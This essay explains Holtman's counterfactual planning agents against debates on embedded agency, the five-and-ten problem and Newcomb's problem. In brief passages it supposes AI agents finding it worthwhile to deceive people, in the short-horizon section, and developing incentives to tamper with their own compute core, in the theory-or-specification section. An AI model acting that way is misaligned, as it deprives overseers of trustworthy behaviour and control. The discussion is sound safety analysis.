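# Holtman's two-diagram method for defining the counterfactuals an AI agent plans with

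## Why an agent's counterfactuals are said to be ill-defined

A planning agent is a computer program that predicts what each of its possible actions would bring, then takes the one with the best prediction. Its predictions about the other actions concern things that never happen, and researchers call such predictions counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) defines the term broadly, as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities, and notes that deep questions about them remain unanswered. AI safety researchers ask more narrowly whether anyone can properly define the counterfactuals a program needs when the program is itself part of the world it makes predictions about. Some of them think nobody has managed it. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Koen Holtman answered that two diagrams are enough to define them.

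### A courier and two roads

Suppose a robot courier crosses town every morning, either by the motorway or by a back road. One morning in ten there is an accident on the motorway. The motorway takes 20 minutes on a clear day and 80 after an accident. The back road takes 40 minutes, or 60 when an accident pushes other traffic onto it.

A causal diagram of this example has a node for each quantity (accident, route, travel time) and an arrow from each cause to its effect, so accident and route both point to travel time. A policy is a function that gives the agent's action in each situation. Reward is a numerical score for the outcome, here minus one point per minute of travel. Expected utility is the average total reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The motorway's expected utility is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−80) = −26 and the back road's is −42, so the best policy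 is to take the motorway.

Those two figures come from what Judea Pearl, whose *Causality* is the standard work on the subject, calls an intervention. The planner sets the route directly, recomputes whatever the route affects, and leaves the rest alone. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe this as surgery that cuts the link between an act and its usual causes. Intervening on an act is different from observing it. If the town's human drivers use the back road only when the radio reports an accident, seeing one of them there is strong evidence of an accident, but sending the robot that way doesn't cause one.

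Pearl reserves the word "counterfactual" for questions about a particular case. For example, if the robot took the motorway this morning and needed 80 minutes, a counterfactual question is how long the back road would have taken *this morning*. To answer it, we infer from the 80 minutes that there was an accident, change the route, and recompute with the accident still in place. The answer is 60 minutes, whereas the intervention gave an average of 42. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals for the actions of language models. Counterfactuals in Pearl's sense require a richer model. *Agent Incentives* describes this as a structural causal model, in which hidden variables carry all the randomness and fixed functions determine everything else.

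A planner has no outcome to explain yet, so it usually needs only the intervention. Writers on AI alignment tend to use "counterfactual" both for interventions and for reasoning about outcomes that have already happened. The term *planning counterfactual* can refer to what a planner's model predicts from an action, whether or not the agent takes it.

### An agent inside its world

The courier example is simple partly because whoever drew the diagram stood outside it and left the route open. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argue that an agent in the real world gets no such help. Their character Alexei plays a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels, and he can hold the whole game in his head and try different inputs there. Emmy, whom they call an embedded agent, lives in the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of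 stuff, has no clean boundary where inputs and outputs cross, and can reason about herself. Other things in her world may copy her or predict her.

Emmy's own action is one more fact about the environment. If she knows enough about herself, she can work out in advance which action she will take, and then every alternative contradicts something she knows.

An agent's counterfactuals can be undefined even in ordinary probability theory. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain it will not take the action, this is zero divided by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent that plans by conditioning on its own actions will therefore do whatever it starts out certain it will do, regardless of what else it knows about the world. The same problem arises in *Superintelligent Agents Pose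 Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that answers questions instead of pursuing goals. If a hypothetical question contradicts the system's training data, any probability could pass as a valid answer.

### Five dollars or ten

The difficulty is worse when the agent reasons with logic instead of probability, as the five-and-ten problem shows. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money matters. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent, A, and the universe, U, are two short programs that can each refer to the other's code. U returns whatever amount A takes. A spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A takes 5, U returns x, and if A takes 10, U returns y". If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

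The search succeeds, although one would expect it to find nothing. To see why, let P be the sentence "if A takes 5, U returns 5, and if A takes 10, U returns 0", and reason as follows.

1. Suppose P has a proof. Then A, given enough time, finds it and takes the 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well. In ordinary logic "if X then Y" is false only when X holds and Y fails. When X is false, the whole sentence is true whatever Y happens to be.
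4. So if P has a proof, P is true. A can prove this much itself, because it has its own code to reason from.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, covers exactly this case: whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. In symbols, a proof of □P → P yields a proof of P.
6. So P does have a proof. A finds it and takes the 5.

The logic is valid, because "if I take the 10, I get 0" and "if I take the 10, I get 10" are both true of an agent that is not going to take the 10. The mistake is to use such a sentence to predict what taking the 10 would bring. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious counterfactual. It is also self-confirming, since A leaves the 10 because of P, and P is true because A leaves the 10. A therefore never sees a payout that contradicts it. More thinking time does not help either, since A found the proof through a long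 search.

They admit they rigged the example a little by making the 10 the default. An agent that looks for any proof about payoffs, shortest first, does take the 10, because the genuine proof is very short. But replacing U with a program that behaves identically and is harder to predict makes the genuine proof longer while barely lengthening the spurious one.

People do not get stuck like this. In a comment under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the forum version of this material, Demski suggests that people may hold equally absurd beliefs about the option they don't choose. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think they would have to be blind to take the $5. That belief is harmless because they are already taking the $10. A formal agent can hold the same sort of belief about taking the $10, and so take the $5.

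The counterfactuals can be defined by leaving the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, so that no action has probability zero, but this does not make them sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent predicts disaster if it goes right, because it would then be insane, so it keeps going left for a bad reason.

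Forced exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random and learns what happens, is the more serious remedy. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it can treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing general from them. Even then, the lessons can mislead. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not punish a single random theft, either because it was unforeseeable or because punishing a fluke seems pointless, but would reject an agent that habitually steals. Exploration therefore measures the effect of acting unpredictably, which differs from the effect of acting predictably when someone is predicting the agent's behavior. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* gives the opposite failure, in which predictors cannot tell when the agent is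 exploring.

Garrabrant also objects in the comments that an agent that can't be reset will eventually do something irreversible while exploring, such as switching itself off. He grants that if designers give the agent private random bits and guarantee that nothing else in the world responds to them, they have in effect given it a causal counterfactual. But he objects that this guarantee implicitly restores the separation between agent and world.

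Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the five-and-ten problem looks trivial from outside. Whoever poses it has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a gap where the agent fits, and they consider making that division to be most of the problem. They are also not satisfied by the answer that counterfactuals are subjective, something the agent makes up, because intelligent agents evidently do *something* when they decide and no one can yet write down what. Holtman disagrees with them about whether a designer may simply make the division on the agent's behalf.

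### If the program had answered differently

A stranger kind of counterfactual arises when an agent faces copies or predictors of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe two perfect psychological twins in separate rooms who must each cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent that reasons by Pearl's interventions defects, because her choice cannot affect her twin's. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

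Under functional decision theory, their alternative, she asks which output of *this very decision procedure* would be best. Both twins run the procedure, so they get the same answer, much as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. She cooperates and gets the million.

To get there, she has to consider defecting, the option she rejects. But her decision procedure is a fixed function, so there is no possible world in which it returns "defect" on that input, just as there is none in which the sum has a different answer. She needs a logical counterfactual, which is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output it does not give. A definition would have to settle which other facts change along with that output (surely her twin's choice) and which stay the same (ideally the rest of arithmetic). David Lewis's account of counterfactuals,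 the best known in philosophy, does not help because it makes every counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause true, which is the same problem as in the five-and-ten trap.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their theory needs an operator they do not know how to define, one that takes a logical sentence and returns the scenario in which the sentence is true. Instead, they give the agent a ready-made graph of which facts depend on which computations, and then apply Pearl's surgery as before. Pearl explained how to find causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for logical arrows, a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares call "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical, arguing that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. The analogy is limited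 because mathematicians reason this way before they know the answer, while the agent in the five-and-ten problem gets into trouble by working its answer out.

Jessica Taylor, formerly a researcher at MIRI, has argued against taking logical counterfactuals literally. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is a program called A, and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X. If the robot could still have taken action Y, there must be a world where A outputs Y, and that world is incoherent. Taylor argues that no good account of such worlds exists, and that in a sense none could, because reasoning about them eventually leads to a contradiction.

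Taylor offers two solutions. The first denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. The agent just doesn't know yet what it will do, and it chooses by what it can prove follows from each option. This is tidy, but it brings back the problem of spurious proofs, and two agents with different knowledge will struggle to agree on whether a choice was good. Taylor prefers the second solution, in which, if the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been different from A, and it would have seen that different code when it looked. This doesn't require an incoherent world, but it makes what the robot sees now depend on what it would do later, which breaks the usual order of cause and effect.

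There is a good objection to this second route. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays ten dollars. To evaluate going right, it must imagine that it had always been a different program, one that goes right despite that history. The most likely worlds containing such a program may be odd in many ways. Going right may pay well in some of them, but that is a poor reason to go right in the actual world. Taylor replies that it would be even odder for a perfect maximizer to choose the worse option. That seems correct, but it does not show that the replacement worlds are a good guide to action, and Taylor concedes that the theory is unfinished.

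### Where the problem stands

In late 2025, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues still described logical counterfactuals as "not yet mathematically well-defined" in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, and they set out to do without them. Their agent is unsure which program it is, so it can consider an action without imagining an impossible world. It shifts its belief towards universes in which it takes that action, and if those universes tend to contain similar agents acting similarly, it can cooperate with its twin.

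But this agent still conditions on its own action, so the earlier problem returns. It can believe that departing from its current policy would be strong evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe, in which case it never departs and never learns whether it was right. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for *any* deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make exactly that policy the agent's best response. This is very close to the five-and-ten problem, with probabilities in place of proofs. Their ideal agents are also impossible to compute. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a related agent that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this design fails, but the paper's results are mixed.

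Other recent work starts from causal models and does not use impossible worlds. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) restates the main decision theories in structural equations, a standard tool of causal inference, and has agents maximize a model of their own counterfactual utility. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) say that an agent could have done otherwise only if it could have carried out some sequence of steps with the observations and resources it had.

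*My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a forum essay from the other camp, seeks a stricter solution, in which an agent makes good decisions while fully believing whatever it has proved, including about itself. For Troll Bridge, a harder problem related to five-and-ten, the essay also mentions an "easy" solution, which is to give the agent its counterfactuals separately instead of deriving them from logic.

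Holtman takes that approach, building counterfactuals on Pearl's mathematics. Holtman is a computing scientist and systems architect who does self-funded AI safety research and takes part in AI standardization. The paper appeared in January 2021. In February, a post in the series *Counterfactual Planning* presented the same construction on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research.

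## Holtman's answer: a counterfactual is a second model

Holtman starts from a world model, a mathematical model whose variables stand for observable things in a real or imagined world. To get a counterfactual, you copy a world model and edit the copy. All the agent designs in the paper build on that step.

### A red die that always shows 6

Holtman's example is a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. The diagram has a node X for the green die, a node Y for the red die and a node S for the score, with arrows from X and Y to S. An annotation above each node gives the function that sets its value. The function for each die assigns probability 1/6 to every number from 1 to 6, and the function for the score adds X and Y.

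You can read the diagram as a plan for a simulator that follows the arrows and writes a value into each node. The probability that S is 12 is then the chance that the next run writes 12 into S. Formally, the diagram means that the probability of any complete result is the product of the probabilities of the green number, the red number, and the score given those two numbers. The annotations give all three. The probability of a double six, for example, is 1/6 × 1/6 × 1 = 1/36.

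Let f be this diagram, which represents the factual world, and let c be a copy in which the constant 6 replaces the annotation above the red die. The change raises the average score from 7 to 9.5. Holtman posits that c defines a counterfactual world, so nobody has to work out which possible world is closest to ours or prove anything about a throw that never happened. But the method doesn't favor one edit over another. Someone could answer "what if the red die always showed 6?" with a copy in which a suspicious opponent also swaps the green die, and that copy would be just as well defined.

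Holtman says the method is, at a deeper level, Pearl's system. But the paper avoids Pearl's definitions. It also avoids his notation for interventions, which Holtman considers a poor fit for complicated edits. Pearl wrote mainly for statisticians who use causal models as theories about the real world, and philosophers still argue about that use. Holtman suspects the argument has affected research on artificial general intelligence and made the status of mathematical counterfactuals there "more precarious than it should be".

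The definitions don't quite support one number in the dice example. Holtman gives 5/6 as the probability that the counterfactual score beats the factual one. That is right if the green die lands the same way in both worlds, because the counterfactual score is then higher whenever the factual red die shows less than 6. If the green die is thrown separately in each world, the counterfactual score is higher in 160 of the 216 equally likely combinations, a count Holtman does not do. The probability is then 20/27, or about 0.74 instead of 0.83. The paper's definitions fix the probabilities inside each diagram, but not how a throw in one relates to a throw in the other. An appendix places all the variables on one sample space, so the probability must have some value, but this doesn't determine which.

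The missing piece is a shared set of background conditions, which Pearl's strict counterfactuals need and interventions do not. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim (2025) compute a strict counterfactual by running two or more altered versions of the model on the same background conditions and finding the joint probability of the results. The figure of 5/6 has to be computed this way, with the throw of the green die as the shared condition. They also note that no randomized experiment can measure some of these joint probabilities.

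The gap doesn't matter for Holtman's agents, because a planner never compares worlds throw by throw. It computes an average in each copy and then compares the averages, as the courier did with −26 for the motorway and −42 for the back road. Those figures are the same whether or not the accidents in one copy coincide with those in the other. Patrik Hoyer of the University of Helsinki made the same point to Pearl, arguing that someone choosing an action doesn't need strict counterfactuals. Holtman's counterfactuals are therefore closer to interventions, though Holtman's edits can be more drastic than setting one variable.

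### Trying every policy in its own copy

The next diagram in Holtman's paper shows an agent and its environment over time. Each time step has a state node and an action node. The state has an arrow to the action, and both have arrows to the next state. Every action node is labeled π, which is the agent's policy function. Every state node after the first is labeled S, which no longer means the dice score. It is now a function that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The labels are the same at every time step, which means that the policy function and the laws of the environment don't change over time.

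The diagram treats the agent's sensors and motors as part of the environment. The agent's compute core is the part that turns sensor signals into action signals. An arrow into an action node represents a signal reaching the compute core, and an arrow out of it represents a command. The diagram does not specify π, so it describes any agent in this environment.

To say how the agent chooses, Holtman uses a causal influence diagram, which is a causal diagram with added decision nodes and utility nodes that together define a best policy. In this one, the action nodes become decision nodes and each time step also gets a reward. The expected utility is

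U = E(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

where E means the average over all possible runs, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy, π*, comes from the following procedure.

1. Copy the diagram, turn its decision nodes into ordinary nodes, and write a candidate policy π′ above all of them.
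2. Compute U in that copy.
3. Do the same for every other possible policy, and let π* be the one with the highest U. A fixed rule breaks ties.

No real computer can check every policy this way, so the paper also allows an algorithm that does a reasonable job of finding a policy with a high U.

The planning counterfactuals come from the copies. An agent that faces a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill evaluates the ten in a copy where it takes the ten. Nothing in that copy implies that it takes the five, so a spurious proof cannot rely on a false "if" clause. There is also no division by zero, because the agent takes the ten with certainty in that copy. The copy does need an entry in S for taking the ten, so the definitions require S to supply a full set of probabilities for every combination of state and action, including actions the agent will never take.

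### The learning world and the planning world

So far we have assumed that the agent knows S from the start. A real agent has to learn S, and Holtman draws two diagrams to model this. Earlier work with causal influence diagrams, such as *Agent Incentives*, uses a single diagram for the whole agent. Holtman thinks this hides much of what the learning system does.

The learning world is the one in which the agent acts and collects observations. Holtman takes the agent diagram and adds an observational record, a list that grows by one entry per time step. Each entry holds the new state, the previous state and the action between them. The list may start empty or with observations from earlier training. A learning function ℒ turns the record o into a prediction function L, the agent's learned approximation of S. Learning is perfect if L eventually equals S, which is generally impossible outside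 toy worlds. It is reasonable if L eventually comes close enough to S by a standard suited to the application.

The planning world is a model that the compute core builds to work out the best policy. It has the same form as the causal influence diagram above, except that it starts from the agent's current state s and uses L in place of S. The factual planning agent, which Holtman calls FP, joins the two worlds with one equation:

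π(o, s) = π*ₚ(s), where the planning world p defines π*ₚ and L = ℒ(o).

The left side is what the agent does in the learning world, given its record and current state. The right side is the best policy in the planning world. At each time step, the core reads the current state, computes L from the record, builds a planning world, finds the best policy there, and outputs that policy's action for the current state. The environment then responds according to S, the record gains an entry, and the core builds a new planning world from the new state.

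A run of bad luck shows why it matters to keep S and L apart. Suppose the robot courier's first ten mornings include six accidents, and the chance of an accident in its L is 0.6. In its planning world the motorway averages 56 minutes and the back road 52, so it takes the back road. In the learning world the chance is still 0.1 and the motorway still averages 26 minutes, so the robot's counterfactual about the motorway is well defined but wrong.

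Even when L is accurate, the planning world leaves out the observational record, so the agent in it never learns anything new. FP therefore has no reason to try a road just to find out how long it takes. Holtman's variant FPX deals with this by adding forced exploration.

### A different program in the compute core

The two worlds also differ in what runs inside the agent. In the learning world, the compute core learns from a record and builds planning worlds. In the planning world, a fixed policy function replaces it. Holtman later said explicitly, in a comment under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), that the planning worlds in the paper's main examples contain a compute core running different software, while the physical world outside the core stays the same.

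This is close to Taylor's preferred solution, in which a robot that acted differently would have had different source code, though Holtman's forum post doesn't draw the comparison or mention logical counterfactuals. Holtman's version avoids the awkward question of what history would have produced a program that behaves this way, because the planning world starts at the current state, with the past already settled. What the agent has already seen also doesn't depend on what it does later.

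A causal model also returns a score for any action, however strange the edit to the model, but the world it scores may be implausible. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes an agent that plans in a causal model from which it has cut its own influence on other agents' decisions. A commenter on the post asked what this agent would predict if it burned the kite that someone was flying, since it must assume that the person's decisions stay the same. Holtman replied that the model would still compute a score, but for a world in which the person goes through the motions of flying a kite that isn't there. He thinks a compute core running different software is more plausible than that, and it does seem to be, because an engineer could put a different program in the same hardware.

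### Planning a few steps ahead

FP is a factual planner because its planning world projects the future of the learning world as well as its learning system allows. A counterfactual planner is an agent whose planning world is designed to differ from its learning world. Holtman's first example, the short time horizon agent (STH), has the same learning world as FP and computes L in the same way. It differs only in its planning world, which ends after N time steps even though the agent keeps acting indefinitely.

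Suppose an investment costs 1 at each of steps 0, 1 and 2 and pays 100 at step 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. The discounted costs are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the discounted payoff is 100 × 0.9⁵, or about 59.05, so FP values the investment at about 56.3 and makes it. An STH agent that plans over three steps counts only the costs, because its planning world stops before step 5, even though its L may predict the payoff accurately. It values the investment at −2.71 and declines.

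Heavy discounting would have a similar but less reliable effect. In this example, the agent would decline only if the discount factor were below about 0.44, and a larger payoff could always make it accept again. No payoff after the cut-off can influence STH, however large.

Holtman sees several safety benefits in this. The agent won't develop new capabilities whose benefits come only after more than N steps, so its human overseers have less to foresee. Mistakes in the reward function about the far future have no immediate effect on safety. The agent's short-sightedness is also a weakness that people could exploit if they ever had to fight it. Holtman considers these benefits small and finds later designs, such as an agent with a stop button, more interesting.

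The benefits are also narrower than the word "short-sighted" suggests, because the window moves forward with the agent. If someone else paid the three installments, an STH agent at step 3 would have the payoff within its window and would act to collect it. The agent would also pursue a long project that produced a net gain within every window, so it could still build up a great deal of capability as long as each addition produced a net gain quickly. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* adds that nobody knows how to choose N. If it is too small, the agent is too limited to be competitive, and if it is too large, the agent may find it worthwhile to deceive people.

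Limiting a planner to N time steps is also hard if its steps vary in length. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that people don't plan in steps of equal length, and expected the same of future AI systems. For example, "I will go to the store" is a single thought, but it covers a large and unpredictable number of small actions.

Holtman replied by making the underlying time step tiny, say a millisecond, and treating "go to the store" as a temporary policy that signals when it has finished. The learning system then has to predict the state of the world when the policy finishes, how much reward the agent will have collected by then, and how long the policy will have taken. The planner strings these policies together until their estimated durations use up the horizon. The cut-off is therefore approximate, and some projected futures run slightly over the horizon while others fall slightly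 short.

The method fails if a system can predict what a chunk of action leads to but not how long it takes. Holtman expected durations to be fairly easy to learn if the observations have time stamps. But a planner that searches for the highest score will tend to favor chunks whose duration it has underestimated, because it can then count rewards that actually fall beyond the horizon. Small timing errors could therefore matter more than their average size suggests.

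### Theory or specification

Every diagram so far represents the policy as a mathematical function that the agent's actions cannot change. But a physical agent might open up its own computer and rewrite the policy. This possibility is a large part of the objection in *Embedded Agency*, which argues that agents must reason about themselves as physical systems whose parts can be modified and can work against each other.

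Holtman answers that a model can serve either as a theory or as a specification. Suppose the dice player throws two ones and writes down a score of 12. This observation refutes the diagram if it is a theory of how the game goes, but if the diagram states the rules, the player has made a mistake. Holtman accepts that the usual agent models are obviously flawed as theories of how an agent is embedded in the real world. Read as specifications, they are instructions to whoever builds the agent, including one to ensure that the policy function in the compute core stays unmodified.

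The definition of FP works the same way. It is a program that someone could run as a simulation once every function is filled in. When S and the starting state are left open, it instead specifies which signals the compute core must send in response to any signals it receives, in any environment.

This is a fair reply to the charge that the mathematics ignores embedding, but it turns part of the problem into an engineering task. Although a specification can't be false, builders can fail to meet it. Holtman grants that both factual and counterfactual planners can develop an incentive to tamper with their own compute core unless designers take steps to suppress it. Builders also control only the core, so they can't specify what other systems will do if those systems copy the agent or predict its choices.

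## Does the definition hold when the model is learned and the agent is part of the world?

The planning world uses L, the prediction function the agent has learned. Holtman's definitions guarantee that L gives a prediction for every action in every state, but they can't guarantee that the predictions are right. The agent learns least from experience about the actions it never takes, and a planner needs predictions for those actions as much as for the others.

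### A prediction function that ignores the action

A capable learning system might acquire a model of the agent's own compute core, either by observing the core or by reading its design documents on the internet. It could then predict the next state, s′, from the current state, s, without looking at the action, a. It would use the model to work out which action the core will send and predict what follows from that. If πₘ is the modeled policy, the resulting function is

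L⁻(s′, s, a) = S(s′, s, πₘ(s))

The action a appears on the left but not on the right. As long as the model of the core is accurate, L⁻ fits every observation in the record, because the core did send the action that the model predicts. But L⁻ is useless for planning, because the planning world unfolds in the same way whichever policy the planner tries. If reward depends only on what happens in the environment, every policy gets the same score. A giant lookup table of which state followed which is a cruder function with the same defect.

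Holtman rules out both by requiring reasonable learning, which means that L must be close enough to S. S describes how the environment responds to the action it receives, regardless of which action a model of the core would have sent. L must therefore be right for all combinations of state and action, including actions the agent would not take, and L⁻ is wrong about those actions. L⁻ would pass a weaker criterion that checked only the combinations in the record.

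L can still contain some self-knowledge. None of Holtman's agents deliberately builds its planning world from a learned model of its own policy. But an agent with limited sensors has to build a model of its surroundings, and that model may include its own hardware. For such agents, Holtman compares sensor readings instead of comparing L with S. The readings in the planning world must match those in the learning world for every state and action.

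So far this only defines success. To meet that definition, a learning system needs more than a record of what the agent did.

### Learning to take the ten

Suppose an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill every day and has always taken the five. Three prediction functions fit its record equally well.

| Prediction function | Payout from taking the 5 | Payout from taking the 10 |
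|---|---|---|
| A: the payout is the bill taken | 5 | 10 |
| B: the ten is worthless | 5 | 0 |
| C: the action makes no difference | 5 | 5 |

An agent that has learned B takes the five again tomorrow, and the new entry in its record also fits B. An agent that has learned C rates the two actions equally, so it also takes the five again if its tie-breaking rule favors the five. A record that contains only choices of the five will never refute either function, however long it grows.

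Engineers usually test a learned function on examples held back from training, but that would not help here because the agent took the five every day. In a 2021 forum comment, Holtman described a test that would help, in which an engineer sets up a state, sends an action that the core would definitely not send in that state, and observes the result. In the example, the engineer makes the robot's arm pick up the ten, gets ten dollars, and rejects B and C. Holtman links this to philosopher Karl Popper's view that new experiments decide between rival theories. The test is easy to run with banknotes, but it is no use for actions that nobody should try even once.

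Random exploration adds such tests to the agent's own record. Suppose the agent picks a bill at random on 10% of days. Half of those picks are fives anyway, so it departs from its habit on 5% of days. The chance that it never departs in 100 days is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A single departure refutes B and C, and from then on the planner takes the ten.

Holtman argues in a comment that exploration will also tend to suppress L⁻, because the record will contain actions that no deterministic model of the core predicts. But computers usually produce "random" numbers with a deterministic algorithm. A learning system that could observe that algorithm could predict the random picks too, and L⁻ would fit the record again. The warning in *Embedded Agency* that an agent must not foresee its own exploration therefore applies to Holtman's agents too.

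If two functions fit the record equally well, most learning systems favor the more compact one. The lookup table grows with every new state, and a function that simulates the core must describe the core as well as the environment, so with a rich record both are likely to be longer than a function that just uses a. Before any exploration, though, this preference can favor the wrong function, since "the payout is always 5" is a very simple rule. Holtman claims only that the preference will "usually" work if the record is large enough, especially if it includes random exploration.

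### The problem as first posed

In his comment, Holtman calls this the standard solution in statistics and engineering to the five-and-ten problem. In his experience, most people in AI, robotics and statistics see it easily, and he does not know why MIRI-style researchers still treat the problem as a major open one.

It solves the problem for an agent that learns by repeated trials. The agent in the original problem has no record of past trials, may choose only once, and reasons by proof. More data would not correct the spurious counterfactual it proves, because that sentence is true.

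Holtman's planner uses no such proofs. If its designers supply S at the start, it takes the ten on the first day without exploration. If they don't and it gets only one choice, it has to rely on what it has learned about money elsewhere. Holtman generally advises against building agents that do the wrong type of self-referential reasoning, which is sensible advice for someone who wants a working agent.

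Demski and Garrabrant, by contrast, study agents that know their own actions because the trouble these agents run into reveals a confusion about what the consequences of an action are, even in a tiny world where everything is known. *Embedded Agency* explicitly denies that they do so out of fear that future machines will run into the same trouble. An agent that avoids the trouble doesn't clear up the confusion.

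Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, thinks the trap catches systems that substitute the logical "if" for a counterfactual one, and that almost any other design would escape it. Leong concludes that escaping it is weak evidence that a design handles counterfactuals well in general. If so, Holtman is entitled to ignore the proof-based agent, but his planner's success with the two bills is little evidence that it can handle harder cases, such as an environment that contains a predictor of the agent.

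### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a highly accurate predictor puts the million in the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

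| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Holtman's planner takes both boxes. Its planning world starts from the current state, in which the million is already there or not. The agent can't see which, so it assigns a probability, q, to the money being there and uses the same q to evaluate every policy. The expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000q, and the expected value of taking both is $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. Yet if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take both boxes average $11,000 and agents that take one average $990,000.

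This answer comes from causal decision theory, which scores an action only by what it causes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the theory as the modern academic standard and notes that Pearl's interventions can formalize it. It also objects that the theory picks low-scoring actions in a broad class of problems where high scores are possible. The theory's defenders answer that the boxes are already full or empty, and that leaving $1,000 behind doesn't change that. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a different formalism would not help, because any version of the theory that makes the prediction causally independent of the act will recommend taking both boxes.

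In Holtman's diagram, the independence arises because the policy, π, appears only at the action nodes. The environment can respond to the agent's actions and to any traces of its past actions, but not to the function that chooses them. The diagram can't represent a predictor that runs a copy of that function, because S would need π as a further input.

A designer could redraw the diagram so that each candidate policy goes into the predictor as well as the action nodes. With a perfect predictor, the copy for taking one box then yields $1,000,000 and the copy for taking both yields $1,000, so the planner takes one. Holtman's definition of a counterfactual allows this edit like any other. The edit amounts to adopting the functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares.

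Causal diagrams can also represent the choice between the two edits. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use diagrams in which the rules that set the variables have their own nodes, and show that these models can distinguish the most important decision theories. But someone still has to decide which parts of the environment count as copies of the policy, which is harder for rough models of the agent than for exact copies. *Embedded Agency* considers the idea that an agent's "logical control" over such a model should drop off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but leaves open how this would work.

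### Whether the test is fair

Holtman does not accept that his planner has failed anything, because he rejects Newcomb's problem as a useful test. He said so in 2022, in reply to Leong's claim that most people on LessWrong reject causal decision theory because of the problem. Holtman answered that most of them had rejected the problem itself as a useful test, and that people who reject it seldom post about it. Neither gave a count, and Holtman did not argue there for rejecting the problem. Rejecting it does fit his aim, which is to design artificial agents with certain safety properties rather than to model every possible form of agency.

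The case for keeping the test is that real environments also respond to policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the examples of human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous car will drive and users who adapt to a recommendation system. They also cite a 2021 result by James Bell and colleagues that, in such environments, agents that learn the value of each action from experience can settle only on a policy that still looks best when the environment is already responding to it. Taking both boxes meets this condition but taking one does not, so the learner can miss the policy with the highest reward.

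Aryal and colleagues built an agent that does better. They scaled the boxes' contents down to $1 and $10 and gave the predictor an accuracy α. An agent that takes one box averages 10α, and an agent that takes both averages 11 − 10α, so the two are equal at α = 0.55. Their agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. In general, the agent guards against the worst case when it has no basis for assigning probabilities, but it seems to succeed here simply because its predicted payoffs can depend on its policy as well as its action. They also gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a planner can work without Holtman's assumption, but not how an agent would learn that something is predicting it.

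Holtman's diagram can represent the example of the drivers, because a driver who has seen a car brake early is reacting to the car's past behavior, which has already affected the state of the environment. A fleet of cars is harder for the method to handle. If a thousand cars run the same policy, drivers learn what to expect of one car by watching the others. Each car, planning alone, treats the fleet's reputation as something it can barely affect, although all the others will make the same choice in the same situation. Software is easy to copy, so such cases could be common even if near-perfect predictors are not, which is a good reason to keep some version of the test.

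### Leong's circle

Holtman made his remarks about Newcomb's problem in reply to a contest. Leong had offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea that counterfactuals are circular, meaning that we can explain them only by using them. Pearl's interventions, for example, presuppose that we could either set a variable or leave it alone, though only one of these happens. Even a mechanical rule such as "if the input is s, write y" covers inputs that never arrive, so avoiding the word "counterfactual" doesn't by itself make a definition non-circular. Leong thinks all justification is circular in the end and so doesn't consider this fatal.

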